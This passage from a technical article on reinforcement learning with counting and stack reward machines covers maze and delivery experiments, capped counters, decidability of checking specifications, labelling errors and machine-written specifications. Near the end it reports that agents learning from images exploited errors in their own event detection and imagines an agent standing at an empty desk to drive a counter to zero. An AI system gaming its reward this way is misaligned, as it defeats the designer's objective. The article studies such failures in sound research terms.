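| top-1 and full stack, counterfactual updates | solved | failed | failed | time spent on updates |
| counters, plain Q-learning | solved | failed | failed | time spent on counter arithmetic |
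| counters, counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed | both kinds of delay |

Varricchione and colleagues suggest the causes in the last column. The entry for stack agents with counterfactual updates in the 5×5 maze comes from their plot's caption. In the main text, they say only that these agents could not learn the task because episodes ended early.

The top two rows give the best evidence about table size, because those agents used the same machine and learning method. The top-1 table has at most 250 rows in the smallest maze, 1,000 in the middle one and 4,000 in the largest. The full-stack table grows with the number of paths. An open grid with the treasure in the opposite corner has 70 shortest paths at 5×5 cells, 48,620 at 10×10 and about 35 billion at 20×20. Walls reduce these numbers, but an exploring agent also takes many longer paths.

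The counting agents' failures in the larger mazes are much weaker evidence about table size. Their machine stores the path as a number in base 4. At step *i* it adds 4^*i* times the direction's value, which is 3 for "right", by repeatedly adding 4. Recording "right" takes 786,432 additions at step 10 and about 825 billion at step 20. Episodes therefore ran out of time before the agent could finish the task.

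A program could store the same number and update it with ordinary multiplication, which takes almost no time. This would break the rules of a counting machine but would show whether the agent can learn such a large table. The full-stack agent's results suggest that it can't within the same training period, since that agent's table has just as many cases and its machine has no slow arithmetic.

Counterfactual updates had a similar problem, because the set of observed stacks keeps growing in a maze. The top-1 agent solved all three mazes without these updates but only the smallest with them. The limit on running time reversed the usual advantage of counterfactual learning, and the ranking might have been different with a limit only on environment steps.

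For the nested maze with several treasures, Varricchione and colleagues trained only the two stack agents with plain Q-learning, because they expected the other agents to run out of time. The top-1 agent learned the task in both the 10×10 and the 20×20 maze, but the full-stack agent had not learned it in either by the end of training.

### Deliveries

In the delivery task, the agent made eight deliveries per episode on a 20×20 grid. Varricchione and colleagues compared three learning methods, each with three views of the stack. In the third method, which was hierarchical, a higher-level policy chose among small policies that saw only the top symbol.

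| What the agent sees | Plain Q-learning | Counterfactual updates | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| top symbol | solved | solved | solved |
| top two symbols | failed | solved | solved |
| whole stack | failed | solved | solved less consistently |

In the delivery task, the agents with counterfactual updates learned fastest, whichever view they had. This is the opposite of the maze result, because few different stacks occur in the delivery task.

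With plain Q-learning, agents that saw more of the stack performed worse. If there are three types of destination, a top-1 policy has 4 cases per grid cell, a top-2 policy has 13 and a full-stack policy has 9,841. For 400 cells, their tables have 1,600, 5,200 and about 3.9 million rows for each machine state. The full-stack agent's reward stayed at −1 throughout. The top-2 agent also failed, although its table is only about three times as large as the top-1 table. With unlimited training, the top-2 agent could in principle do at least as well as the top-1 agent, because it can ignore the second symbol.

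The second symbol can help the agent plan. If the next delivery is to a clothing store and the one after that to a shopping mall, the agent can choose the clothing store nearest to a mall. Varricchione and colleagues think this is why the hierarchical agent learned faster with two symbols than with one.

In another experiment, agents had to make four deliveries per episode in training and eight in testing. The top-1 and top-2 agents succeeded at the longer task if they were trained with counterfactual updates or the hierarchical method. The agents trained with plain Q-learning did not, though their rewards were still rising.

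These agents could transfer what they had learned because their tables have no separate rows for long lists. An agent that has learned to deliver to a clothing store can use the same rows whether three or seven deliveries remain. The researchers left full-stack agents out of this test. Such an agent would start each test with a list of eight destinations but have no experience with lists longer than four.

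### A failure caused by undefined events

In 2025, Donnelly and colleagues compared their monitoring formulas with counting machines. In their version of the letter task, the agent visits A only once and observes a number *N* there. It must then observe B, C and finally D *N* times. They used Q-learning with a table and tested each value of *N* from 1 to 10 in 20 runs per method.

For *N* up to 3, the agent with a formula learned faster than the counting agent with plain Q-learning but slower than the counting agent with counterfactual updates. For larger *N*, both counting agents failed every time, while the agent with a formula still succeeded.

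This failure came from the choice of events, not from a limit on how much a counter can store. The researchers had arbitrarily given the counting machine only three number events, A with the value 1, 2 or 3, so it had no rule to apply when the agent observed a 4. Seven more events, each with a rule that adds the right amount to the counter in one move, would have fixed the problem without any more states or counters.

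The experiment therefore tests how the two systems encode events. A formula that can match any number would be just as useful for a task that needs no memory.

The difference in learning speed is also hard to interpret because the agents received different rewards. The agent with a formula got 100 for success, −40 for failure, 10 for each change in the formula and 2 for each new combination of formula and position. The counting agents got 1 for each correct step, −1 for failure and, at least with counterfactual updates, 0.1 for each new combination. Relative to the reward for progress, the formula agent's exploration bonus was twice as large as the counting agents' bonus.

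Donnelly and colleagues also tested what happens if the agent can't see the state of the formula. They fixed *N* at 1 and trained each agent for 1,000 episodes. Agents that could see the state learned to succeed every time, with or without rewards for intermediate steps. An agent trained with RMLGym, an earlier system that hides the state, did not learn the task reliably.

With *N* = 1, a small finite machine would be enough for this task, so even a finite memory is of little use to an agent that can't see it. But the agents also explored at different rates. If the exploration rate fell after each episode, as is usual, the RMLGym agent was still choosing about 28% of its actions at random at the end of training, while the others chose almost none that way. One wrong letter ends the task, so random actions would have caused some failures even under a good policy.

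### When a network replaces the table

A neural network computes its output from the environment state and the machine's configuration, given as a list of numbers, rather than looking it up in a table row. The size of this input depends on how many bits the memory takes up, not on how many values it can have. Storing one of *M* values takes log₂ *M* bits, rounded up, because each bit doubles the number of values that can be distinguished.

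| What the policy sees | Bits for *n* = 20 | Bits for *n* = 40 | Bits for *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top symbol, four directions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| one counter | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| two counters | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| whole stack, four directions | 41 | 81 | 2,001 |

A count takes about log₂ *n* bits, a stack with two symbols about *n* bits, and a stack of directions about 2*n* bits. For stacks, the table grows exponentially with *n*, but the network's input grows only linearly. The number of cases is unchanged, however, and the network does well only if it can generalise from the cases it has seen to those it hasn't.

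Whether the network can generalise depends partly on the encoding. In Bester's thesis, the network receives the machine state as a list of zeros with a single 1, and each counter value as an ordinary number. Counts of 7 and 8 are then similar inputs, so what the network learns about one affects the other. Donnelly and colleagues also recommend giving numeric memory to a network as numbers, but warn that this doesn't restore the convergence guarantees that are lost when memory can take infinitely many values.

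A single number is a poor way to encode a stack. Networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, which represent whole numbers exactly only up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. A base-4 code with the digits 1 to 4 can exceed this after 12 moves. Rounding then affects the last digit first, which records the latest move, and the agent needs that move to turn back. Using a separate input for each stack position avoids the problem.

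In 2023, Bester and colleagues ran the first test of counters with a network. They trained deep Q-networks to collect one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration. ChatGPT had turned a description of the task into a formal language and then into an automaton. Each of the ten trials lasted 12,000 steps. The task is regular and the counters never change, so the counting machine and the finite machine necessarily gave similar results.

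The puck-steering task in the thesis is a better test because it uses its three counters. The environment state is 12 continuous numbers, so a table is impractical. Over ten runs of up to 500,000 steps, Bester and colleagues found that networks with counterfactual updates learned much faster than an ordinary deep Q-network. This held whether the agent received a reward only at the end or a reward that depended on its distance from the target.

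The new method for counting machines also did better than the existing method for finite machines, but this was because it made four times as many network updates per environment step, not because it used counters. With the distance-based reward, it did about as well after 100,000 steps as the existing method did after 400,000. The existing method could also be set to make that many updates per step.

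Counterfactual updates can also reintroduce the blow-up in the store of past experience. In the published algorithm, every real step adds one stored experience for each combination of machine state and counter values, but the store's capacity grows only with the number of machine states. With ten possible values for each of three counters, a store meant for a million steps would hold the experience from only 1,000. Limiting these updates to counter values that have occurred reduces the problem.

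### Recurrent policies

In the experiments with machines, the policy could read at least part of the machine's memory. Without a machine, a policy has to build its own memory from what it observes. A recurrent network does this by keeping a list of internal values from one step to the next and updating it at each step.

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* shows that one common type of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), can use its memory cells as counters and learns to do so in practice. Another common type, the gated recurrent unit, can't count this way when its numbers have limited precision.

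Retracing a path demands more of an LSTM, but capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle in a small maze. If the LSTM has 64 cells and each works as a counter that rises by at most one per step, there are at most (*t* + 1)⁶⁴ combinations of values after *t* steps, which is enough to give every path of up to 256 moves its own combination. The network also has to learn, from the rewards alone, a code that it can read backwards. The first move matters again only at the end of the return trip, so training has to connect events almost a whole episode apart.

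Varricchione and colleagues compared a recurrent policy with a stack machine in a continuous world with moving balls. The agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto its stack for each. The agent must then empty the stack by touching ball 0 or ball 1, depending on the symbol on top. After each correct touch, the machine pops the symbol and the ball moves to a random place.

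All three agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a network's action probabilities directly. One used a top-1 policy with the stack machine. The other two had no machine; one used ordinary PPO and the other used recurrent PPO, with LSTM cells.

On a 17×17 map, the agent with the stack learned the task very quickly, apart from a small early dip. The recurrent agent improved considerably, but its results still varied a lot at the end of training. The ordinary agent improved only late and remained the worst of the three. On a 20×20 map, the agent with the stack succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, while the other two did not learn the task.

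Lack of memory can't explain the recurrent agent's failure, because an LSTM has more than enough for this task. Four of the eight balls are even and four are odd, so there are only 70 possible stacks, and seven bits are enough to store which one it is. The agent also chooses the order in which it touches the balls. If it always touched the even balls first, it would later have to touch ball 1 four times and then ball 0 four times, so it would only need to count its touches, although accidental contact with other balls makes this plan harder to follow.

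The experiment compares memory that a designer supplies with memory that a network has to learn. The agent with the stack received the right symbol at every step and could also see which stage of the task it was in. A finite machine could have supplied the same information, since the stack never holds more than eight symbols. Measuring how much the view of the stack matters for a network would require comparing top-1 and full-stack policies that both use PPO, as the maze experiments did with tabular policies.

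PPO learns only from the actions of its current policy, so it can't use counterfactual updates. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also tried soft actor-critic, an off-policy method for neural networks, with counterfactual updates for the stack. The training never finished within the time their server allowed for each job.

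## Choosing a machine to specify an objective

In the maze experiments, Varricchione and colleagues shrank the policy table by hiding most of the stack from the policy. The machine kept its whole stack, so the task stayed the same. Limiting the machine's own memory can also save space, but it may change which behaviour earns the reward.

### Capping a counter or a stack

Suppose an agent has to collect letters from a mail room and deliver them all. The machine adds one to a counter for each letter collected and subtracts one for each delivery. It gives a reward of 1 when the deliveries bring the counter back to zero. To save space, the designer caps the counter at 3. If the agent collects five letters before delivering any, the machine gives the reward after the third delivery, with two letters still undelivered.

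| Event | Letters in the bag | Capped counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifth letter | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| delivery | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| delivery | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| delivery | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent earns the full reward with two letters still in its bag. A stricter machine might withhold the reward until the agent signals that it has finished, and treat any delivery made with the counter at zero as a mistake. With the same cap, that machine rewards an agent that stops after three deliveries and fails one that delivers all five.

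A cap on the count is harmless if it doesn't change the reward for any continuation that can still happen. This is true when the rule has a threshold, such as "deliver at least three letters", or when the mail room never holds more than three letters.

A short episode can also make a cap harmless. A cap at the bound that Bester and colleagues calculate from the episode length never takes effect, and a cap at half the episode length is still harmless if collecting a letter and delivering one each take a step. In a 20-step episode, an agent that has collected 11 letters has at most nine steps left, so it cannot bring even a counter capped at 10 down to zero.

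The last two justifications depend on facts outside the machine. If someone later raises the limit from 20 steps to 40, the same machine will reward an agent that collects 15 letters and delivers ten. It is safer to send the machine to a terminal state without reward if a letter arrives while the counter is full. This still changes the objective, because collecting too many letters is now a failure, but the machine never rewards an incomplete delivery.

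Capping a stack can make a task impossible. Suppose the maze machine's stack holds at most three directions, and further pushes have no effect. After the path "up, up, left, up", the stack is "left up up *Z*", without the last "up". The agent should now go down, but the machine penalizes every move except "right". Making only the moves that avoid a penalty also fails, because the exit is four moves away and the stack allows only three.

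There is rarely a good reason to take these risks. A counter that goes up to a million needs only 20 bits, while the policy table is much larger. The designer can keep the counter exact and limit the policy's input to whether the count is 0, 1, 2, or at least 3. The policy may then choose worse actions, but it still earns the reward only for the intended behaviour.

### What a designer can check before training

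Before spending computing time on a specification, a designer may want to check whether any sequence of events earns the reward, and whether the specification gives the same rewards as another one, such as an older version or a colleague's.

A program can answer both questions for finite machines by searching their states. It marks the initial state, then repeatedly marks any state that an event can lead to from a marked one, until it finds no new states. If no marked state has a transition with a positive reward, the agent can never earn a positive reward. To compare two machines, the program searches through pairs of states, one from each machine, and looks for an event that produces different rewards. Given letter machines with caps of 3 and 10, it would find that their rewards differ after four letters, at the third delivery.

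A stack has infinitely many possible contents, so a program can't list them all. But it can work out, for each symbol *z* and each pair of states *p* and *q*, whether the machine can start in *p* with *z* on top and arrive in *q* just after removing *z*. The program begins with the moves that pop *z* directly. If another move replaces *z* with two symbols, the program checks whether it has already found a way to remove one and then the other. The maze machine has four states and five stack symbols, so there are only 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 combinations to check. From the results, the program can determine which states and top symbols occur together, and therefore whether any rewarding move is possible.

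Comparing two deterministic stack machines is much harder. Researchers had wondered since the 1960s whether a program could always do it, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that one can. Colin Stirling bounded the running time in 2002, but the bound is far too large to guarantee a practical method. Machines with a single counter are easier to compare. Böhm, Göller and Jančar proved in 2013 that if two of them differ, they differ on a fairly short string, whose length is polynomial in the number of states.

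These theorems concern machines that accept or reject strings, while reward machines output numbers. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) converts a finite reward machine into an automaton that accepts or rejects strings, where each letter is a pair of an event and a reward. The automaton follows the reward machine as long as the rewards in the string are correct, and moves to a rejecting state at the first wrong one. Two reward machines give the same rewards for every sequence of events exactly when their automata accept the same strings. The same construction works for a stack machine that gives rewards only when it reads an event.

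No program can always determine whether there is a sequence that satisfies two deterministic stack machines at once, such as one for the task and one for a safety rule. If one of them is a finite machine instead, the question is easy to answer, because a single stack machine can run both. This is a good reason to write safety rules as finite machines where possible.

With two counters, no general method can determine whether the agent can earn the reward or whether two machines agree. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters can simulate any computer program. For any program, a designer can therefore build a reward machine that carries out one step of the simulation at each environment step, whatever the event, and gives a reward of 1 if the program stops. The agent can earn the reward exactly when the program stops, and Turing proved that no method can determine whether every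 given program stops. Likewise, the machine agrees with one that always outputs 0 exactly when the program never stops. Forbidding silent moves doesn't help, because the construction makes none. A designer can still check many particular machines by hand. In the office errand, for example, a successful run with one item of mail shows that the agent can earn the reward.

| Machine | Can the agent ever earn the reward? | Do two specifications agree? |
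|---|---|---|
| finite | decidable, by a quick search | decidable, by a quick search |
| one stack, deterministic | decidable, by a quick search | decidable, but no practical guarantee |
| two counters | undecidable | undecidable |

A fixed episode length makes every entry in this table decidable, provided that silent moves are also limited. Without that limit, a two-counter machine could run forever within a single environment step. The office machine can reach at most 30,603 configurations in 100 steps, which a program can list in moments. Comparing two stack machines by listing their configurations may still take exponential time.

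Xu and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that two machines may give the same rewards on every sequence the environment allows but differ on others. If the mail room never holds more than three letters, the capped and uncapped machines agree in this weaker sense. A program can check this by running both machines together with a model of the environment, but it has to repeat the check if the mail room changes.

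### What has to run alongside the policy

A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can run without the reward function, but a policy that reads a reward machine's state needs the machine, its memory and the labelling function whenever it runs. The 250-row table for the maze doesn't include these components.

The machine's memory takes little space, and the labelling function is usually the hard part. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use hand-written labelling functions that rely on the simulator, and a robot in a real building has no simulator. *RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model to label camera images instead. Querying this model at every step took too much computation for online training, so the researchers trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. Donnelly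 and colleagues report that running their monitor alongside the agent adds a delay, although they expect better code to remove much of it.

Labelling errors do more lasting damage to counts and stacks than to many finite machines. If the reward machine for the coffee task fails to register the coffee, the agent can go back for another cup. But a counter that fails to register one A stays one too low, so the machine requires one C too few at the end. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

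With a stack, a mistake can stay hidden until the agent is on its way back. If the machine misses "left" in the path "up, up, left, up", the stack holds three "up" symbols. The first step back is still correct. The agent should then go right, but the top symbol is "up", which signals a move down. Every symbol below the gap is popped one move too early.

Even a sensor that is right 99% of the time can make a count of rare events badly wrong. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office grid where two of the 108 cells have coffee. In 10,800 visits to random cells, the agent would be at a coffee cell 200 times, and the sensor would detect 198 of these. It would also give 106 false alarms in the other 10,600 visits, so a report of coffee would be correct 198 times out of 304, or about 65% of the time. A counter that added one for each report would reach 304 instead of 200.

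Keeping a probability for each machine state, as Parac and colleagues do, reduces the damage from wrong labels. In one experiment, *RM-VLM* flipped 2% of the labels at random in a small grid world. An agent that trusted every label succeeded in 55% of episodes on a task with ordering rules, down from 99%, and in 70% on a task with a safety rule, down from 95%. An agent that kept probabilities over machine states succeeded in 79% and 85%, respectively.

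This remedy can't repair labels that are often wrong. In a robot task that required closing and locking a drawer and a window, the agent succeeded 53% of the time with the vision model's labels and 97% with correct ones. The method also needs an estimate of how often each kind of label is wrong.

Tracking probabilities would be easy with one counter, since a count of up to 100 needs only 101 probabilities for each machine state. A stack is much harder. If the detector can't distinguish between two directions at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible stacks.

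Labelling errors during training also change what the agent learns to do. In experiments with agents that learned from images, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found that simple methods tended to exploit errors in their own event detection, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. A counter would give such an agent more to exploit. For example, if the detector sometimes reports a delivery at an empty desk, the agent could stand there until the count reaches zero.

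In some tasks, the program can check the stack for errors. For example, in a maze where every move succeeds, the directions on the stack should add up to the agent's current position relative to the start. If they don't, the stack is wrong and the program can stop the agent.

### Where specifications come from

Researchers wrote most of the counting and stack machines in these experiments by hand. Language models can now write finite-state machines from a plain-language description. In a 2023 test by Bester and colleagues that involved no counting, ChatGPT wrote an automaton with rules for collecting mail, delivering it and breaking a decoration, but the researchers had to add rules for steps when nothing happens.

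In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the machine, the code for the labelling function, and an instruction for each machine state. One model drafts these and another criticises them over several rounds, and a person can correct the result. The researchers also had open models of different sizes write specifications for 1,000 grid tasks, and used another language model to judge them. Larger models were correct more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machine than the labelling code, so a correct machine doesn't guarantee a correct specification.

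*RM-VLM* (November 2026) reports a stricter test. The model Gemma-4-31B wrote finite machines for twelve tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 runs, its machine was equivalent to an expert's on every sequence of events, and the other six machines were malformed. When the researchers supplied the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct. They trained their agents with the expert's machines, so the policy results don't reflect the six failures. They acknowledge that their machines can't count. Repeating the test with stacks would be harder, because checking a model's answer would require comparing two stack machines.

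Designers can also compile a machine from a specification in a formal language, such as temporal logic for finite machines. For counts, the nearest equivalent is the monitoring language of Donnelly and colleagues, in which the designer writes a formula that existing software can run. For stacks, Varricchione and colleagues point to LR grammars, which describe exactly the languages that deterministic stack machines recognise. Programmers have used parser generators such as Yacc for decades to turn these grammars into stack machines. The designer would still have to add the rewards, and a parser that looks one symbol ahead may give them a step late.

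Another option is to learn the machine from recorded episodes, called traces. Xu, Wu and colleagues use the L\* algorithm, which keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. The agent fills in the entries by trying sequences in the environment. Histories with identical rows become one machine state, so the algorithm applies the test for distinguishable histories to a finite sample. If the reward depends on an unbounded count, the table keeps gaining distinct rows as episodes get longer.

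Other methods differ mainly in what they must know in advance:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* starts with a one-state machine and infers a new one whenever the rewards don't match. It needs no labelling function, but the user supplies possible conditions or templates for them.
- *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) turns the search for a machine and a labelling function into a logic problem that a standard solver can handle.
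- Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn both with a neural network from raw observations and rewards. They told the network how many kinds of event there were.

All of these methods learn finite machines, and even these can be difficult to learn. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or events grows. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, if the rewards are noisy, the learner fits the noise and produces an impractically large machine.

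A finite learner can also introduce a cap that nobody chose. If no trace contains more than three letters, a machine that stops counting at three fits the data. The method of Parac and colleagues removes even more information, because it simplifies traces by deleting steps without events and then merging identical neighbours, so AABCC becomes ABC. This works well for tasks about order, but the learner can no longer distinguish two As in a row from five.

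Outside reinforcement learning, Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet published an algorithm in 2022 that learns machines with one counter. It needs a teacher that can report the counter's value, which an ordinary environment doesn't do.

Learning from traces also requires someone to have already decided what the objective is. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person judges it. In that case, the learned machine describes what the person rewards, including any mistakes in their judgments.

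### Richer languages and mistakes

Donnelly and colleagues argue that a more expressive language reduces reward misspecification because designers can state tasks more precisely. The capped counter supports their argument, because a designer with only finite machines must choose a limit for the count, and the wrong limit rewards behaviour the designer did not intend.

A counting machine can also have fewer rules to get wrong. Suppose the office errand has six kinds of event: mail, the last item of mail, coffee, a delivery, a broken decoration, and nothing. With three states and four possible zero-test results, the designer has to write 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 rules. The finite machine for up to ten items of mail has 66 states and 396 rules, and the one for up to a hundred items has 30,906 rules. A mistake in the counting machine is also easier to notice, since it usually affects many different counts.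 A mistake in the finite machine might affect only the case of exactly 37 items of mail and 12 coffees, which might never come up in testing.

Each entry in a counting machine also specifies two counter changes, and published examples show that experts easily make mistakes. Bester and colleagues' letter machine rewards ACBC, which is not in the language it is meant to recognize. Varricchione and colleagues' maze machine can give its reward too early if the agent passes back through the start. The counting machine in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison has no rule for numbers above 3. More expressive machines are also harder to check, so such mistakes are more likely to remain when training begins.

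Donnelly and colleagues measured how well agents learn from a specification, not how often designers write the wrong one. To test their claim, researchers could ask people or language models to specify the same tasks in both kinds of language and count the errors. For now, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a richer language removes errors caused by being unable to state the objective, but makes other errors possible. If a finite machine of manageable size can express the objective exactly, the richer language offers little benefit.

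When a task needs counters, a designer can still get some of the advantages of both counting and finite machines. A program can convert the counting machine into a finite one for the planned episode length and compare it with a second version that someone else wrote independently. The policy can still use the short counting machine.

### Three objectives

Suppose a robot has to bring at least three soil samples to a base. The quota is fixed, so a finite machine is enough, with four states for no samples, one, two, and three or more. On a grid of 25 cells, the policy table has 100 rows, one for each combination of cell and state. A program can check everything about this machine almost instantly, and a language model can probably write it. The main risk is a false detection, which would let the robot return with two samples. For a quota of 500, a machine with a counter that counts down would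 be shorter to write than a finite machine. If all the samples come from one pit, the policy still needs to depend only on whether the counter has reached zero, not on its exact value.

Suppose the robot has to collect however many parcels are waiting and deliver each one to the same place. If the shelf holds at most 20, a finite machine with 41 non-terminal states can do this: 21 for the possible counts while collecting, and 20 for the parcels left to deliver. If nobody knows the limit, the designer should use one counter without a cap. The policy needs only the machine's state and the zero-test as input from the machine, which again gives 100 rows. A sensor that detects an empty bag would help by revealing a wrong count at the end of each round. If the robot also had to make a coffee for each parcel, the machine would need a second counter, and the designer should check the machine by search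 up to the planned episode length.

The last objective is to return from a maze by the same route. If the designer would accept any safe way back, a finite machine with two non-terminal states is enough, one for the outbound trip and one for the return. If the robot must retrace its steps, the best choice is a stack with room for the longest possible path and a policy that reads only the top symbol. This policy needs 250 rows.

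No quick general method can compare this stack machine with a second version, but a program can test it on every short path. There are 1,364 outward paths of one to five moves. Pairing each with every return path of the same length gives about 1.1 million runs, which take a few seconds. The test should include the exit event whenever a path passes through the start, so that it would catch the mistake in the published machine, which already appears on the outward path "up, down, left".
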